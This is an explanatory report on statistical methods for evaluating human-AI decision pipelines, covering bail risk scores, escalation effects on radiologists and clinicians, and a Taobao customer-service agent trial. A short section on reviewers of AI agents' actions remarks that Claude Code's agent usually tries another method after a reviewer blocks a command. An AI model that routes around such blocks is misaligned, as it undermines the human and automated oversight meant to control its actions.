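A simplified example shows how a judge can fail such a test. In group A, 40% of the people the judge releases miss court. In group B, the judge releases 900 of 1,000 people and detains 100, and 80 of those released miss court. A very lenient judge releases 980 of 1,000 comparable people from group B, and 90 of them miss court. Even if the other 20 would all have missed it, the total would be 110. So at most 110 − 80 = 30 of the first judge's 100 detainees in group B would have missed court, a lower rate than among the people the judge released in group A.

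The judge has then released people with an average risk of 40% and detained people with an average risk of at most 30%. Private information can't explain this if the judge predicts accurately and applies the same standard to both groups. Different aims could explain it only if they led the judge to treat the groups differently, perhaps because jail does more harm to people in group A.

Rambachan analysed the same number of New York decisions and found that at least 32% of judges made decisions inconsistent with this kind of reasoning, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. That supports Kleinberg and colleagues' view that many judges make avoidable prediction errors, but it doesn't show that a model should replace all judges.

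### A trial of a risk score

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether a judge saw a risk score. The score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses age and nine criminal-history factors to rate the risks that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. The judge can require cash bail or release the person on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit.

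The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. One judge heard all the cases in the original study of this trial, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), so the results may not apply to other judges.

The researchers count cash bail as correct if the person would have been rearrested after release on a signature bond, and as unnecessary otherwise. They therefore cannot observe the outcome they need when the judge required cash bail, even if the person paid it and went home.

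| Judge's decision | PSA's recommendation | Judge without PSA | Judge with PSA | Needed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 | Known |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 | Known |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 | Missing |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 | Missing |
| Total | | 943 | 948 | |

Apart from sampling error, these data show exactly how much seeing the PSA changes the judge's error rate, though not the error rate itself. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. Without the PSA, the judge releases 750 people, of whom 150 are rearrested and 600 are not. With it, the judge releases 740, of whom 135 are rearrested and 605 are not, so there are 15 fewer mistaken releases.

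The number of people who got unnecessary bail is unknown in both groups. But because of the randomisation, both groups should contain about the same number of people, K, who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge required unnecessary bail from K − 600 people without the PSA and K − 605 with it, a reduction of five. In total, the judge makes 20 fewer errors with the PSA, or two percentage points, whatever K is. The judge's error rate without the PSA depends on K and could be anywhere from 15.5% to 40%.

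With this method, the researchers don't need to know why the judge made each decision, which is a major advantage over adjusting for recorded differences. The method does require that showing the judge the PSA affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption could fail if the judge told defendants their scores and they changed their behaviour as a result. The PSA in one case also must not influence the judge's decision in another, which is why the researchers used only first arrests.

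In the real data, the judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 75.5% of cases after seeing it and 69.9% without seeing it. But seeing the PSA made no significant difference to the overall error rate, mistaken releases or unnecessary bail. The judge also required cash bail about as often with the PSA (25.6%) as without it (25.2%).

### The algorithm on its own

No defendant in the trial had their bail set by the PSA alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate bounds (the lowest and highest possible values) for how the PSA would compare with the judge. As in McNemar's test, only the cases where the PSA and the judge disagree affect the comparison.

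When deciding without the PSA, the judge released the defendant in 195 cases where the PSA recommended cash bail, and the outcomes are known. If 49 of these defendants were rearrested, matching the 25% rate in the data overall, the PSA's recommendation would be right in those 49 cases and wrong in the other 146. The PSA would then have made 97 more errors than the judge in these cases.

In another 89 cases, the judge required bail from someone the PSA would have released. If none of these people would have been rearrested, the PSA would be right about all of them and would make eight more errors than the judge overall. If all of them would have been rearrested, it would make 186 more. The PSA's error rate would therefore be between about 1 and 20 percentage points higher than the judge's.

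The other half of the trial, in which the judge saw the PSA, helps narrow this range. There, the judge required bail against the PSA's recommendation in 7.4% of cases, compared with 9.4% when the judge did not see it, so fewer of the outcomes needed to evaluate the PSA are missing. Randomisation made the two groups comparable, so the researchers can use outcomes from either group. In this example, this narrows the range from about 19 points to at most 15.

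The actual bounds show that the PSA alone would require significantly more unnecessary bail than the judge. The difference in mistaken releases was generally not significant. The PSA's overall error rate was significantly higher than the judge's for non-white defendants, but for all defendants together the comparison depends on how bad each kind of error is. The judge is clearly preferable if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data don't establish which is better. The 2024 version of the paper also gave ratios of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. Only about 5% of cases led to a new violent crime, so by that measure almost all bail is unnecessary, and a stricter rule looks worse.

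These findings need not contradict the New York study, because the two studies made different comparisons. Kleinberg and colleagues held the release rate fixed and found that a model was better than judges at choosing whom to detain. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge alone required it in 25%. Its extra unnecessary bail recommendations could come from the strictness of its formula, even if it ranks defendants well. A county could use the same risk ratings with a more lenient formula. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method could evaluate that formula with the existing data, because it works for any rule that analysts can apply to every case.

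They used this flexibility to test Llama 3, a language model from 2024, by giving it the PSA's inputs and asking it to choose between release and bail. The model required unnecessary bail significantly more often than the judge did. This is weak evidence about what language models can do because it comes from one old model and one prompt. A different prompt might have made the model more lenient.

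The researchers also used the bounds to study routing, looking for a rule that would follow the PSA only where doing so would reduce errors even in the worst case. The rule they found left nearly all decisions to the judge and followed the PSA only for defendants with a warning for violence and fairly high scores on the other two risks. It improved the worst-case error rate by just 0.4 percentage points, so there is little reason to adopt it.

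The scoring behind all of these results depends only on what a person would do if released without bail, so it counts bail as correct even if the person would also have committed the crime with bail. Finding out whether bail prevented anything would require stronger assumptions.

### Narrowing the range

Without an experiment, analysts have to decide how much to assume about the people judges detain. Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases with identical records and releases 800 people, of whom 160 fail. The table shows what an analyst could conclude the failure rate would have been if the judge had released everyone.

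| What the analyst assumes or knows | Failure rate if everyone is released |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the 200 detained | 16% to 36% |
| The detained are as risky as the released | 20% |
| The detained are between one and two times as risky | 20% to 24% |
| A lenient judge released 950 of 1,000 comparable people, and 205 failed | 20.5% to 25.5% |

An exact answer requires a strong assumption, which the lenient judge's cases contradict. At least 20.5% of the defendants would fail, so, leaving chance aside, the detained must be riskier than the released. Combining the last two rows gives a range of 20.5% to 24%, which may be narrow enough to base a decision on.

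*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops methods for evaluating algorithms under limits like the one in the third row. Most earlier methods assumed that the recorded information accounts for the judges' choices. As with Gao and Yin's Γ, analysts can't tell from one judge's data which limit is correct, so they should report how their conclusions change with the limit. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* develops the approach in the last row, which uses differences between judges and relies on random assignment instead of a guess about the detained.

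*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the harder question of how accurate an algorithm can be for a given level of fairness between groups. If judges have more information than the algorithm, the data give only a range of answers. An exact answer again requires positivity and outcomes that are missing at random.

Bounds may also help when a court wants to replace a risk score that it has already tested. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) tested such bounds in simulations based on the Dane County data, with hypothetical models that alert the judge to high-risk defendants. The cases without the PSA showed how the judge decides when there is no alert. The simulated judge responded more to alerts from more precise models. Real judges may not, so the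 simulations are better evidence about how the bounds perform than about how alerts affect judges.

### Actions that a reviewer blocks

These methods could also help evaluate reviewers of AI agents. An operator that assigned actions at random to several reviewers could use contraction to test whether a model would do better than the stricter ones. It would take the actions that the most lenient reviewer allowed, have the model block the riskiest of them, and measure how much of the recorded harm those blocks would have prevented.

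Contraction needs a more lenient reviewer to start from, so it would not work with a single automated reviewer. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this case, where a model accepts everything on one side of a threshold and outcomes are known only for what it accepts. The model can also change the cases it receives. For example, Claude Code's agent usually tries another method after a block, so a stricter classifier would receive a different mix of commands. Data collected under the old threshold may then not predict results well under the new one.

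Contraction also can't evaluate blocks on actions that every reviewer would stop, and these actions are often the most dangerous. Letting some of them through to see what happens could cause serious harm. An operator can sometimes run a blocked command on an isolated copy of the system instead and observe the result, but no similar test exists for a defendant in jail.

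## How escalation changes reviewers' behaviour

Experiments show that a reviewer's verdict on a case often depends on how the case reached them. The verdict can change when the reviewer is told that the model has deferred, or when the other cases in the queue are different. Weighting and similar adjustments correct for which cases reached a reviewer, but they usually assume that a doctor, for example, would read a scan the same way whether it came from the general queue or from a model that had declined to answer. Simulations of deferral rely on the same assumption when they reuse answers that people gave before anyone added a model.

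### Telling people that the model deferred

The camera-trap study *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* tested the assumption directly. Bondi, Koster and colleagues recruited 198 people through Prolific and asked them whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal. The model had deferred on all 80, and the researchers chose them so that its own answer was right for half. They varied whether participants were told that the model had deferred and whether they were shown its prediction. Each participant saw 20 randomly allocated photographs under each of the four combinations.

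| Human accuracy | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral notice | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral notice | 61.9% | about 58.9% |

The notice alone raised human accuracy by 3.5 points, which increased people's advantage over the model on these photographs from 8.4 to 11.9 points. An evaluator who relied on answers given without the notice would underestimate the benefit of escalation by about 30%.

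Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. Alternatively, people may have paid less attention to photographs without a notice, because they saw both kinds in one session and may have assumed those were easier. If so, part of the 3.5 points would disappear in a pipeline that never used the notice.

Showing reviewers only the model's prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points on photographs the model got wrong and raised it by 5.1 points on those it got right. Without any message, reviewers already agreed with the model on 69.6% of the photographs it got right, which left fewer answers for a correct prediction to change. At these rates, showing the prediction would help on average only if the model were right on more than 63% of escalated cases. It was right on 57.7% of the photographs it escalated, but a rule that escalated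 more cases would probably raise that figure. The best message for reviewers may therefore depend on the escalation threshold.

The researchers doubt that their exact results would hold for other datasets or levels of expertise, and a study of clinicians supports that doubt. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. These patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of the three. Each clinician treated three patients without AI, then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the system replaced the wrong predictions (and a few right ones) with the message "the model defers to you", but still showed its predictions for the patient's other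 conditions.

The table covers only the conditions whose predictions the system hid or would have hidden.

| | Treatment accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Deferral notice | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed needed treatments as often as when they saw them. Some may have taken the deferral notice as a hint that the condition was absent, although all had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Predictions for other conditions may also have distracted them. Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred, which fits Bondi and colleagues' explanation, but they did not make better decisions as a result.

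The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could account for some of the missed treatments. Experience with decision-support tools may matter too. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used one and by two points among those who had, though Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether this difference was significant.

Knowing that a case was escalated may also make little difference to reviewers. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, describes an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which people performed better when an AI delegated tasks to them, whether or not they knew about the delegation. Part of that improvement could come from which tasks the AI delegated.

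### When positive cases become more common

A router that works well sends reviewers a queue in which the thing they are looking for is much more common. This rise in prevalence, the share of cases that are positive, changes some accuracy figures even if reviewers do nothing differently. Take a radiologist who recalls 80% of women with cancer (the sensitivity) and clears 95% of women without it (the specificity):

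| Per 10,000 women | 0.6% have cancer | 10% have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 60 | 1,000 |
| Correct recalls | 48 | 800 |
| False alarms | 497 | 450 |
| Share of recalls that are right | 8.8% | 64% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.9% | 93.5% |

The radiologist reads every image the same way in both queues, but in the second her recalls look seven times as reliable and her overall accuracy looks slightly worse.

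A sensible radiologist would probably read images differently if escalation raised the prevalence of cancer in her queue. Suppose a faint shadow is three times as common in women with cancer as in healthy women. At a prevalence of 0.6%, a woman with this shadow has a 1.8% chance of having cancer. At 10%, she has a 25% chance. A radiologist who recalls women whenever the chance exceeds 5% would ignore the shadow at the lower prevalence and act on it at the higher one. Her sensitivity would rise and her specificity would fall.

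Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) found a shift in this direction in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. They used screening mammograms of 758 women from a Swedish hospital, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists shared the work of reading each examination twice and discussing suspicious ones. They did this first without AI, then with it at least six weeks later. The researchers compared the three radiologists' decisions with those of the radiologists who had originally screened the women.

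| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 79.8% |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 67% | 74.1% |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 86% | 80.5% |

All three rows cover the same images, so case mix can't explain the differences. But the original readers were different people, had real patients, and could see biopsy histories and reported symptoms. The study radiologists had no earlier mammograms, which probably added to their false alarms. Prevalence may therefore explain only part of the shift.

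AI raised the study radiologists' accuracy by more than six points, but the original radiologists had been almost as accurate without it. The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, so its main effect may have been to bring the study radiologists back towards their usual level of caution. A hospital that relied on the comparison within the study could therefore greatly overestimate what AI would add to routine work.

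*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) provides stronger evidence that the setting matters. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and no radiologist reported recognising a test case. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one session, knowing that they were in a study. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with the 30% that the group had missed in normal work. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed.

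The session differed from normal work in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought the patients were real, which would have narrowed the gap. They also cite laboratory work in which prevalence affected radiologists' confidence ratings but not how well they could tell cancer from healthy tissue, which fits a change in caution better than a change in skill.

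In simpler search tasks, too, people often miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets that appeared half the time, 16% of those that appeared a tenth of the time and 30% of those that appeared a hundredth of the time. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, possibly because its task was easy.

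Researchers often correct for an unusual test set by reweighting the results to ordinary prevalence, but the reweighted results still reflect how reviewers behaved in the test. At 0.6% prevalence, the rates for the Swedish study's radiologists working without AI imply that they would recall 33% of women, while the original screeners' rates imply 1.9%. The same problem could affect tests of AI oversight. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among ordinary prompts, and they might have blocked far more than 13.6% of dangerous commands in a test where half of the commands were dangerous.

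### Who read the case first

Reviewers may also be influenced by who or what gave an earlier opinion. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues studied this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), using mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either an AI or one of five radiologists read each case first and drew boxes around suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then read all the cases and could accept, dismiss or add boxes. For each of these four, the researchers randomised whether a case's first reader was the AI or a radiologist and, separately, whether to reveal this. They set the AI's threshold to match the radiologists' average sensitivity.

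| First reader | First reading: sensitivity, specificity | Final decision: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 84.3%, 84.5% | 90.7%, 83.6% |
| AI | 83.6%, 71.5% | 85.2%, 79.5% |

As the two rows show, the second readers mostly found missed cancers when reading after a radiologist, but mostly removed false alarms when reading after the AI. Much of this difference arises simply because the AI raised more false alarms, so there were more to remove.

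To isolate the second readers' behaviour, the researchers held the first reader's correctness fixed. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI rather than a human, and they interpret this as second readers scrutinising the AI's opinions more closely. But AI errors may be easier to spot than human ones. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms on benign macrocalcifications (larger calcium deposits) but only 21% of those on benign masses. If radiologists seldom mistake macrocalcifications for cancer, the AI's errors were easier to correct than human errors, and holding correctness fixed doesn't remove that difference.

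Randomising whether second readers were told who had read first gives better evidence about behaviour. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew and in 13.6% when they did not. Randomisation should have made the first readers' errors about equally common and obvious in both groups, so knowing who had read first probably made second readers more critical.

Second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly and none that a radiologist had marked. Disclosure doesn't fully explain this, because the readers knew the source of the mark in only seven of the 13 cases. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the AI's frequent false alarms or badly fitting boxes may have obscured its correct marks.

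The researchers also reweighted their results to a prevalence of 0.6%, which gave recall rates of 20.8% with the AI first and 16.8% with a radiologist first. Screening programmes normally recall far fewer women, and the researchers caution that readers may have been more vigilant because the set contained so many cancers. The comparison between randomised groups is more trustworthy than either rate alone.

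### The stable-treatment assumption

These experiments test what statisticians call the "stable unit treatment value assumption". *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reviewers, assuming that a person's decision on a case depends only on the information that person receives about that case at the time. A deferral notice need not violate this assumption if the analyst counts it as part of that information. The prevalence effect violates it because a verdict on one mammogram then depends on the others in the queue.

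Earlier, T(1) stood for whether a human would be right about a case. If behaviour depends on the route, the notation needs two more terms, T(1, π, m), where π is the routing policy and m is the message that accompanies the case. The effect on the escalated becomes the average of

T(1, π, m) − T(0)

over the cases that π escalates. Changing the threshold changes which cases enter this average and may also change the human verdict on each of them.

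A hypothetical example shows both changes. An operator adopts a stricter rule that escalates 400 cases instead of 1,000:

| | Old rule | New rule, same behaviour | New rule, changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated cases (positive ones) | 1,000 (100) | 400 (80) | 400 (80) |
| Sensitivity, specificity | 80%, 95% | 80%, 95% | 90%, 85% |
| Share of positive calls that are right | 64% | 80% | 60% |
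| Overall accuracy | 93.5% | 92% | 86% |

An analyst who adjusted the old results for the new case mix would predict the figures in the middle column. If the higher prevalence made reviewers less cautious, the log would contain the figures in the last column. But a change in sensitivity or specificity doesn't prove that reviewers' behaviour changed, because the positive cases under the new rule may be easier or harder to recognise. A test that gives reviewers the same cases under both rules would rule out that explanation.

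Data from a working pipeline reflect how reviewers behave under its current rule, so they can support a fair estimate for that rule. The estimate may be wrong when an operator uses it to choose another threshold. Palomba and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take behaviour into account.

In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) used records of 114,229 examinations to simulate a system that clears the lowest-risk mammograms without a radiologist. The system would miss some cancers that radiologists had found, but radiologists might find more of the cancers in the remaining examinations. The overall result can therefore depend heavily on how escalation changes reviewers' behaviour.

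| | Lower cut-off | Higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in radiologists' caseload | 36% | 75% |
| Cancers lost that radiologists had found | 30 | 141 |
| Remaining cancers that radiologists had missed | 129 | 66 |
| Prevalence in the remaining examinations | 1.1% | 2.2% |

At the lower cut-off, radiologists would have to find 23% of the 129 cancers they had missed to make up for the 30 lost. At the higher cut-off, even finding all 66 would not be enough. Bernstein and colleagues use 30% as an illustration and stress that nobody knows the true figure, which probably varies with the cut-off.

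For the lower cut-off, 30% seems optimistic if prevalence is the only cause. Prevalence would rise only from 0.8% to 1.1%, and Evans and colleagues thought their own increase from 0.3% to 1% was too small to affect radiologists. A lighter workload, or knowing that the AI had selected these examinations, might help more. Bernstein and colleagues recommend testing radiologists at several cut-offs to find out.

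### Blinding reviewers to the route

An operator can try to keep reviewers' behaviour stable by hiding which cases were escalated. Removing the deferral notice is often not enough, because reviewers can tell from the cases themselves. Nobody told the radiologists in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study how many of the women had cancer, but the researchers believe the radiologists gradually realised that the proportion was high. Effective blinding therefore also requires mixing in ordinary cases.

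Mixing ordinary cases into the escalated queue to lower its prevalence can add a lot of work. Suppose a queue contains 1,000 escalated cases, 10% of them positive, and only one in a thousand ordinary cases is positive. Halving the prevalence to 5% takes about 1,000 ordinary cases, which doubles the work. Reducing it to 1% takes about 10,000, which would defeat the purpose of escalation. Mixing could also cause more missed cancers if it made radiologists as reluctant to report cancer as they are when it is rare. An operator may reasonably prefer a queue with high prevalence, as long as nobody uses its results to predict how the same people would perform on ordinary cases.

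Blinding also lowers reviewers' accuracy when the notice is useful. At the rates Bondi and colleagues found, removing the notice would lose about 35 correct answers per 1,000 deferred photographs. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians might do better with a notice that prompted them to consider the condition than with one that said only that the model had deferred. Small changes in wording can make a difference, as *The message matters* found for recommendations from computer aids that help people look for rare cancers.

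Operators can test this with their own reviewers by randomising the notice. It is probably better to randomise by shift than by case, because reviewers who see cases with and without the notice together may read something into its absence. Operators could also choose the message case by case. Giacchetta and colleagues trained a system to predict when a model's advice would improve a person's decision, and to show the advice only then. On a set of legitimate and fraudulent emails, people were right about 79% of the time without advice, 76% with advice on every email and 81% when the system showed advice on up to 30% of them.

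People may also be more likely to follow advice they have asked for. When the researchers ran the email task with new participants, people followed advice 96% of the time if they had asked for it and 85% if the system had supplied it. The difference may partly reflect which cases people asked about, since they may ask for advice mainly when they are unsure and ready to follow it.

Hidden test cases, like those Evans and colleagues used, can measure how reviewers perform in normal work. To represent escalated cases, they need to enter the same queue with the same notice and be few enough to leave prevalence almost unchanged. Evans and colleagues needed nine months to insert 100, so the method is too slow to detect a sudden change.

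Routers could also adapt as reviewers change. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, propose a router that uses an expert's recent results to predict how reliable they will be on the next case, which could help with fatigue. This requires the outcomes of those recent cases to be known quickly and reliably. Routing would also depend on the reviewer's current state, so an analyst would have to record that state to compare reviewers fairly with the model.

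## Customer chats handed over after an AI agent fails

A customer may be much angrier by the time a failing AI agent hands them to a human agent, whereas a photograph doesn't change when a model defers on it. The human agent's results then depend partly on what the AI agent did, so they would be a poor measure of skill even if both channels had started with the same mix of cases.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. The data cover 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats from August 2024. From 15 August, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent, while the other 345 worked without it.

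The agent used a language model to work out the customer's problem, ask questions and propose a solution. It handled only chats about standard problems, many of them involving payments. These "AI-eligible" chats made up 5.8% of the total. Treated workers could take over one of the agent's chats at any time, and a monitoring algorithm handed chats to them when it detected trouble. They dealt with all their other chats themselves. The platform labelled chats as eligible or ineligible in both groups, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of chat with and without the agent.

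### Effects on all the work

The table shows how treated workers' results changed from the first half of August to the second, compared with the change for control workers.

| Effect of introducing the agent | AI-eligible chats | Other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | −0.412 | +0.091 | +0.055 (not significant) |
| Duration | −15% | −2% | −3% |
| Customers who made contact again within seven days | +2.3 points (not significant) | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.3 points (not significant) |

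The researchers analysed the logarithm of duration and reported the coefficients as percentages. This report converts those coefficients to true percentage changes, so some duration figures differ slightly from the published ones.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent had little effect on whether customers' problems were solved, because repeat contacts hardly changed. The evidence from eligible chats supports this conclusion less strongly. The 95% interval runs from about half a point fewer repeat contacts to five points more, and the researchers found a significant increase of 2.5 points when they analysed the data by hour instead of by day.

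The higher ratings on other chats are surprising, because the AI never handled them. Treated workers switched away from these chats slightly less often and spent six fewer seconds away from each, compared with an average of 213 seconds across all chats. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent freed workers' attention for these chats. Pay may also have mattered, because Alibaba's quality bonus seems to have applied only to ineligible chats, which would give workers a reason to focus any spare attention there.

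Routing some cases to a model can therefore change how well people handle the rest. Ineligible chats were so common that a small gain on them outweighed a large loss on the eligible ones:

0.942 × 0.091 − 0.058 × 0.412 ≈ +0.06.

This is close to the measured overall effect, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A manager who looked only at eligible chats would think the agent had made Taobao's customers less satisfied overall.

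The spillover would also bias an evaluation that had no control workers and used the treated workers' other chats to represent ordinary human service. The rating gap between eligible and other chats widened by 0.503 points (0.412 + 0.091), which overstates the agent's effect on eligible chats by 22%. Randomising chats instead of workers could have caused a similar bias, because the comparison chats would have gone to workers whose attention the agent had freed. Like the MASAI screening trial, this experiment compared two complete ways of working.

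Spillovers can also be harmful. In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas found that AI at a meal delivery company improved the self-reported mood of staff who worked only on chats but worsened it for those who also worked in other channels.

### Results by type of handover

Wang and colleagues then divided 11,069 supervised chats into four types:

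- Technical escalation (44.1%): the algorithm found that the customer needed something beyond the agent's abilities.
- Emotional escalation (8.6%): the algorithm detected frustration or doubts about the service.
- Human-initiated takeover (12.3%): the worker stepped in before the algorithm did.
- No escalation (35.0%): the agent finished the chat alone.

They matched each of these chats to a similar one that a control worker had handled from start to finish. The estimates for each type depend on this matching, whereas those in the first table rely on random assignment.

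| Compared with matched human chats | Rating | Repeat contacts | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | −0.007 (not significant) | +0.4 points (not significant) | +21% |
| Emotional escalation | −0.928 | +6.0 points | +50% |
| Human-initiated takeover | −0.524 | −3.2 points (not significant) | +10% |
| No escalation | −0.858 | −0.6 points (not significant) | −48% |

Technical escalations took longer (19.1% in the paper, before conversion), but customers rated them about as highly as fully human chats. The 95% interval for the rating difference is roughly −0.18 to +0.17, so a large loss of quality is unlikely.

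Emotional escalations had the worst results but were fairly rare. Multiplying each rating loss by its share of chats suggests that they account for about 18% of the total loss, and that chats no worker took over account for about two thirds. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked the agent's style of communication, since these chats didn't lead to more repeat contacts. But the wording may not be the whole problem, because ratings rose in an earlier Taobao experiment, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), in which AI suggested text for workers to send.

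### Damage done before the handover

A log of escalated chats would record the low rating of an emotional escalation under the name of the worker who finished it. Suppose a customer would give these ratings:

| Who handles the chat | Rating |
|---|---|
| A person from the start | 3.4 |
| The agent, then a person | 2.4 |
| The agent alone | 1.5 |

The worker raised the rating by 0.9 points, from the 1.5 the customer would otherwise have given after dealing with the agent. The log contains only the final 2.4, so the worker appears one point worse than a colleague who averages 3.4 on ordinary chats. Equally skilled workers who supervised more AI chats would look even worse.

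In a conversation, the human side of the effect on the escalated could mean a person who handles the chat from the start or one who takes over from the agent, and these can have very different results. The matched comparison estimates the difference between the second and first rows, a loss of one point in this example. This is a fair way to judge the decision to let the agent go first, but it doesn't show whether handing over the chat helped. That depends on the third row, and nobody observed what would have happened if the agent had continued with a frustrated customer.

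Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* quotes Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, as saying that human rescue may not work at all once customers feel strongly negative. The experiment can't test this. Workers may have rescued many of these chats from much lower ratings.

### Who would have become frustrated?

A more basic problem with matching is that escalation type depends on how the customer's conversation with the agent went. Control customers never had that conversation, so nobody knows which of them the agent would have frustrated. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn that researchers often distort experiments by selecting or adjusting on variables like this, which the treatment could have affected.

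Statisticians address this with principal stratification, which groups people by how an intermediate event would turn out under each treatment. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that the treatment can't change these groups, so an effect within one of them has a causal meaning. It is difficult to work out who belongs to which group.

Take 1,000 customers whose recorded characteristics are identical, including their first messages. Some would become frustrated however Taobao handled the chat, perhaps because they want a refund that the rules don't allow. Others would become frustrated only with the agent. (For simplicity, the example leaves out customers whom only a person would frustrate.)

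| Would become frustrated | Customers | Rating with a person from the start | Rating with the agent first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either way | 100 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Only with the agent | 100 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Neither way | 800 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

With the agent, the first 200 customers become emotional escalations and give an average rating of 2.4. If a person had handled them from the start, they would have averaged 2.9, so the true effect is −0.5. But matching can't pick out customers like these in the control group, so it draws from all 1,000, whose average rating with a person is 3.3, and estimates an effect of −0.9. For the 800 calm customers, it estimates −0.3 when the true effect is −0.4.

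These errors cancel out in the average over all 1,000 customers, which is −0.42 with either the true or the matched effects. In the real data, the four matched rating effects average about −0.45 when weighted by share, close to the randomised effect of −0.412. This is good evidence that matching got the total about right, but it could still have assigned too much of the loss to emotional escalations.

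Wang and colleagues matched on twelve characteristics:

- Customer: VIP status, time on the platform and number of earlier chats.
- Worker: experience, plus five measures of workload and performance from before the experiment.
- Chat: type of problem, and the sentiment and urgency of the first message.

All of these were fixed before the agent could influence them, which is sensible, but they may not predict frustration well. On a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (severely negative), average sentiment at the start was 1.73 in chats that later became emotional escalations and 1.84 in technical escalations. The customers who became frustrated had, if anything, sounded slightly calmer at first.

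The matched estimates are correct only under an assumption called principal ignorability. Here, it means that among customers with the same recorded characteristics, those whom the agent would frustrate would rate a fully human chat the same as everyone else. Chen, Harhay and Li (2026), in *Beyond principal ignorability*, call the assumption "fundamentally untestable" and calculate how much a given violation could change the results. Let A be how unevenly an unrecorded trait is spread between the groups, and B how strongly it affects the outcome, both as ratios. The average outcomes of the two groups can then differ by a factor of at most

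A × B / (A + B − 1).

Suppose similar customers would rate a fully human chat 3.4 on average. Hidden differences between customers could explain the entire 0.928-point loss if, for example, requests that the rules allow workers to grant were about 2.8 times as common among customers whom the agent would not frustrate as among those it would, and raised the average rating from about 1.9 to 3.5. Differences that large seem unlikely, so the agent probably did lower these customers' ratings. But much weaker differences could account for a substantial part of the loss.

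*Zero to Hero* (2021) studies online experiments in which a treatment affects only users who trigger some event, and nobody knows which control users would have triggered it. Analysts can then estimate the effect on those users by dividing the overall effect by the share of users who triggered the event. This method also fails here, because the agent affected chats that had no emotional escalation too. Dividing the overall loss of 0.412 points by the 8.6% of chats with emotional escalations would give a loss of 4.8 points, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5.

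With a classifier, an operator could run the model silently on the control cases to see which ones it would have escalated. This doesn't work for a conversation, because customers would have to reply to messages they never received. But Alibaba could run its frustration monitor on the control workers' chats. If it flagged 3% of those customers, compared with 8.6% of the agent's customers, then at least 5.6% of the agent's customers became frustrated because of the agent. The researchers seem to have scored sentiment throughout the conversation only for the supervised chats.

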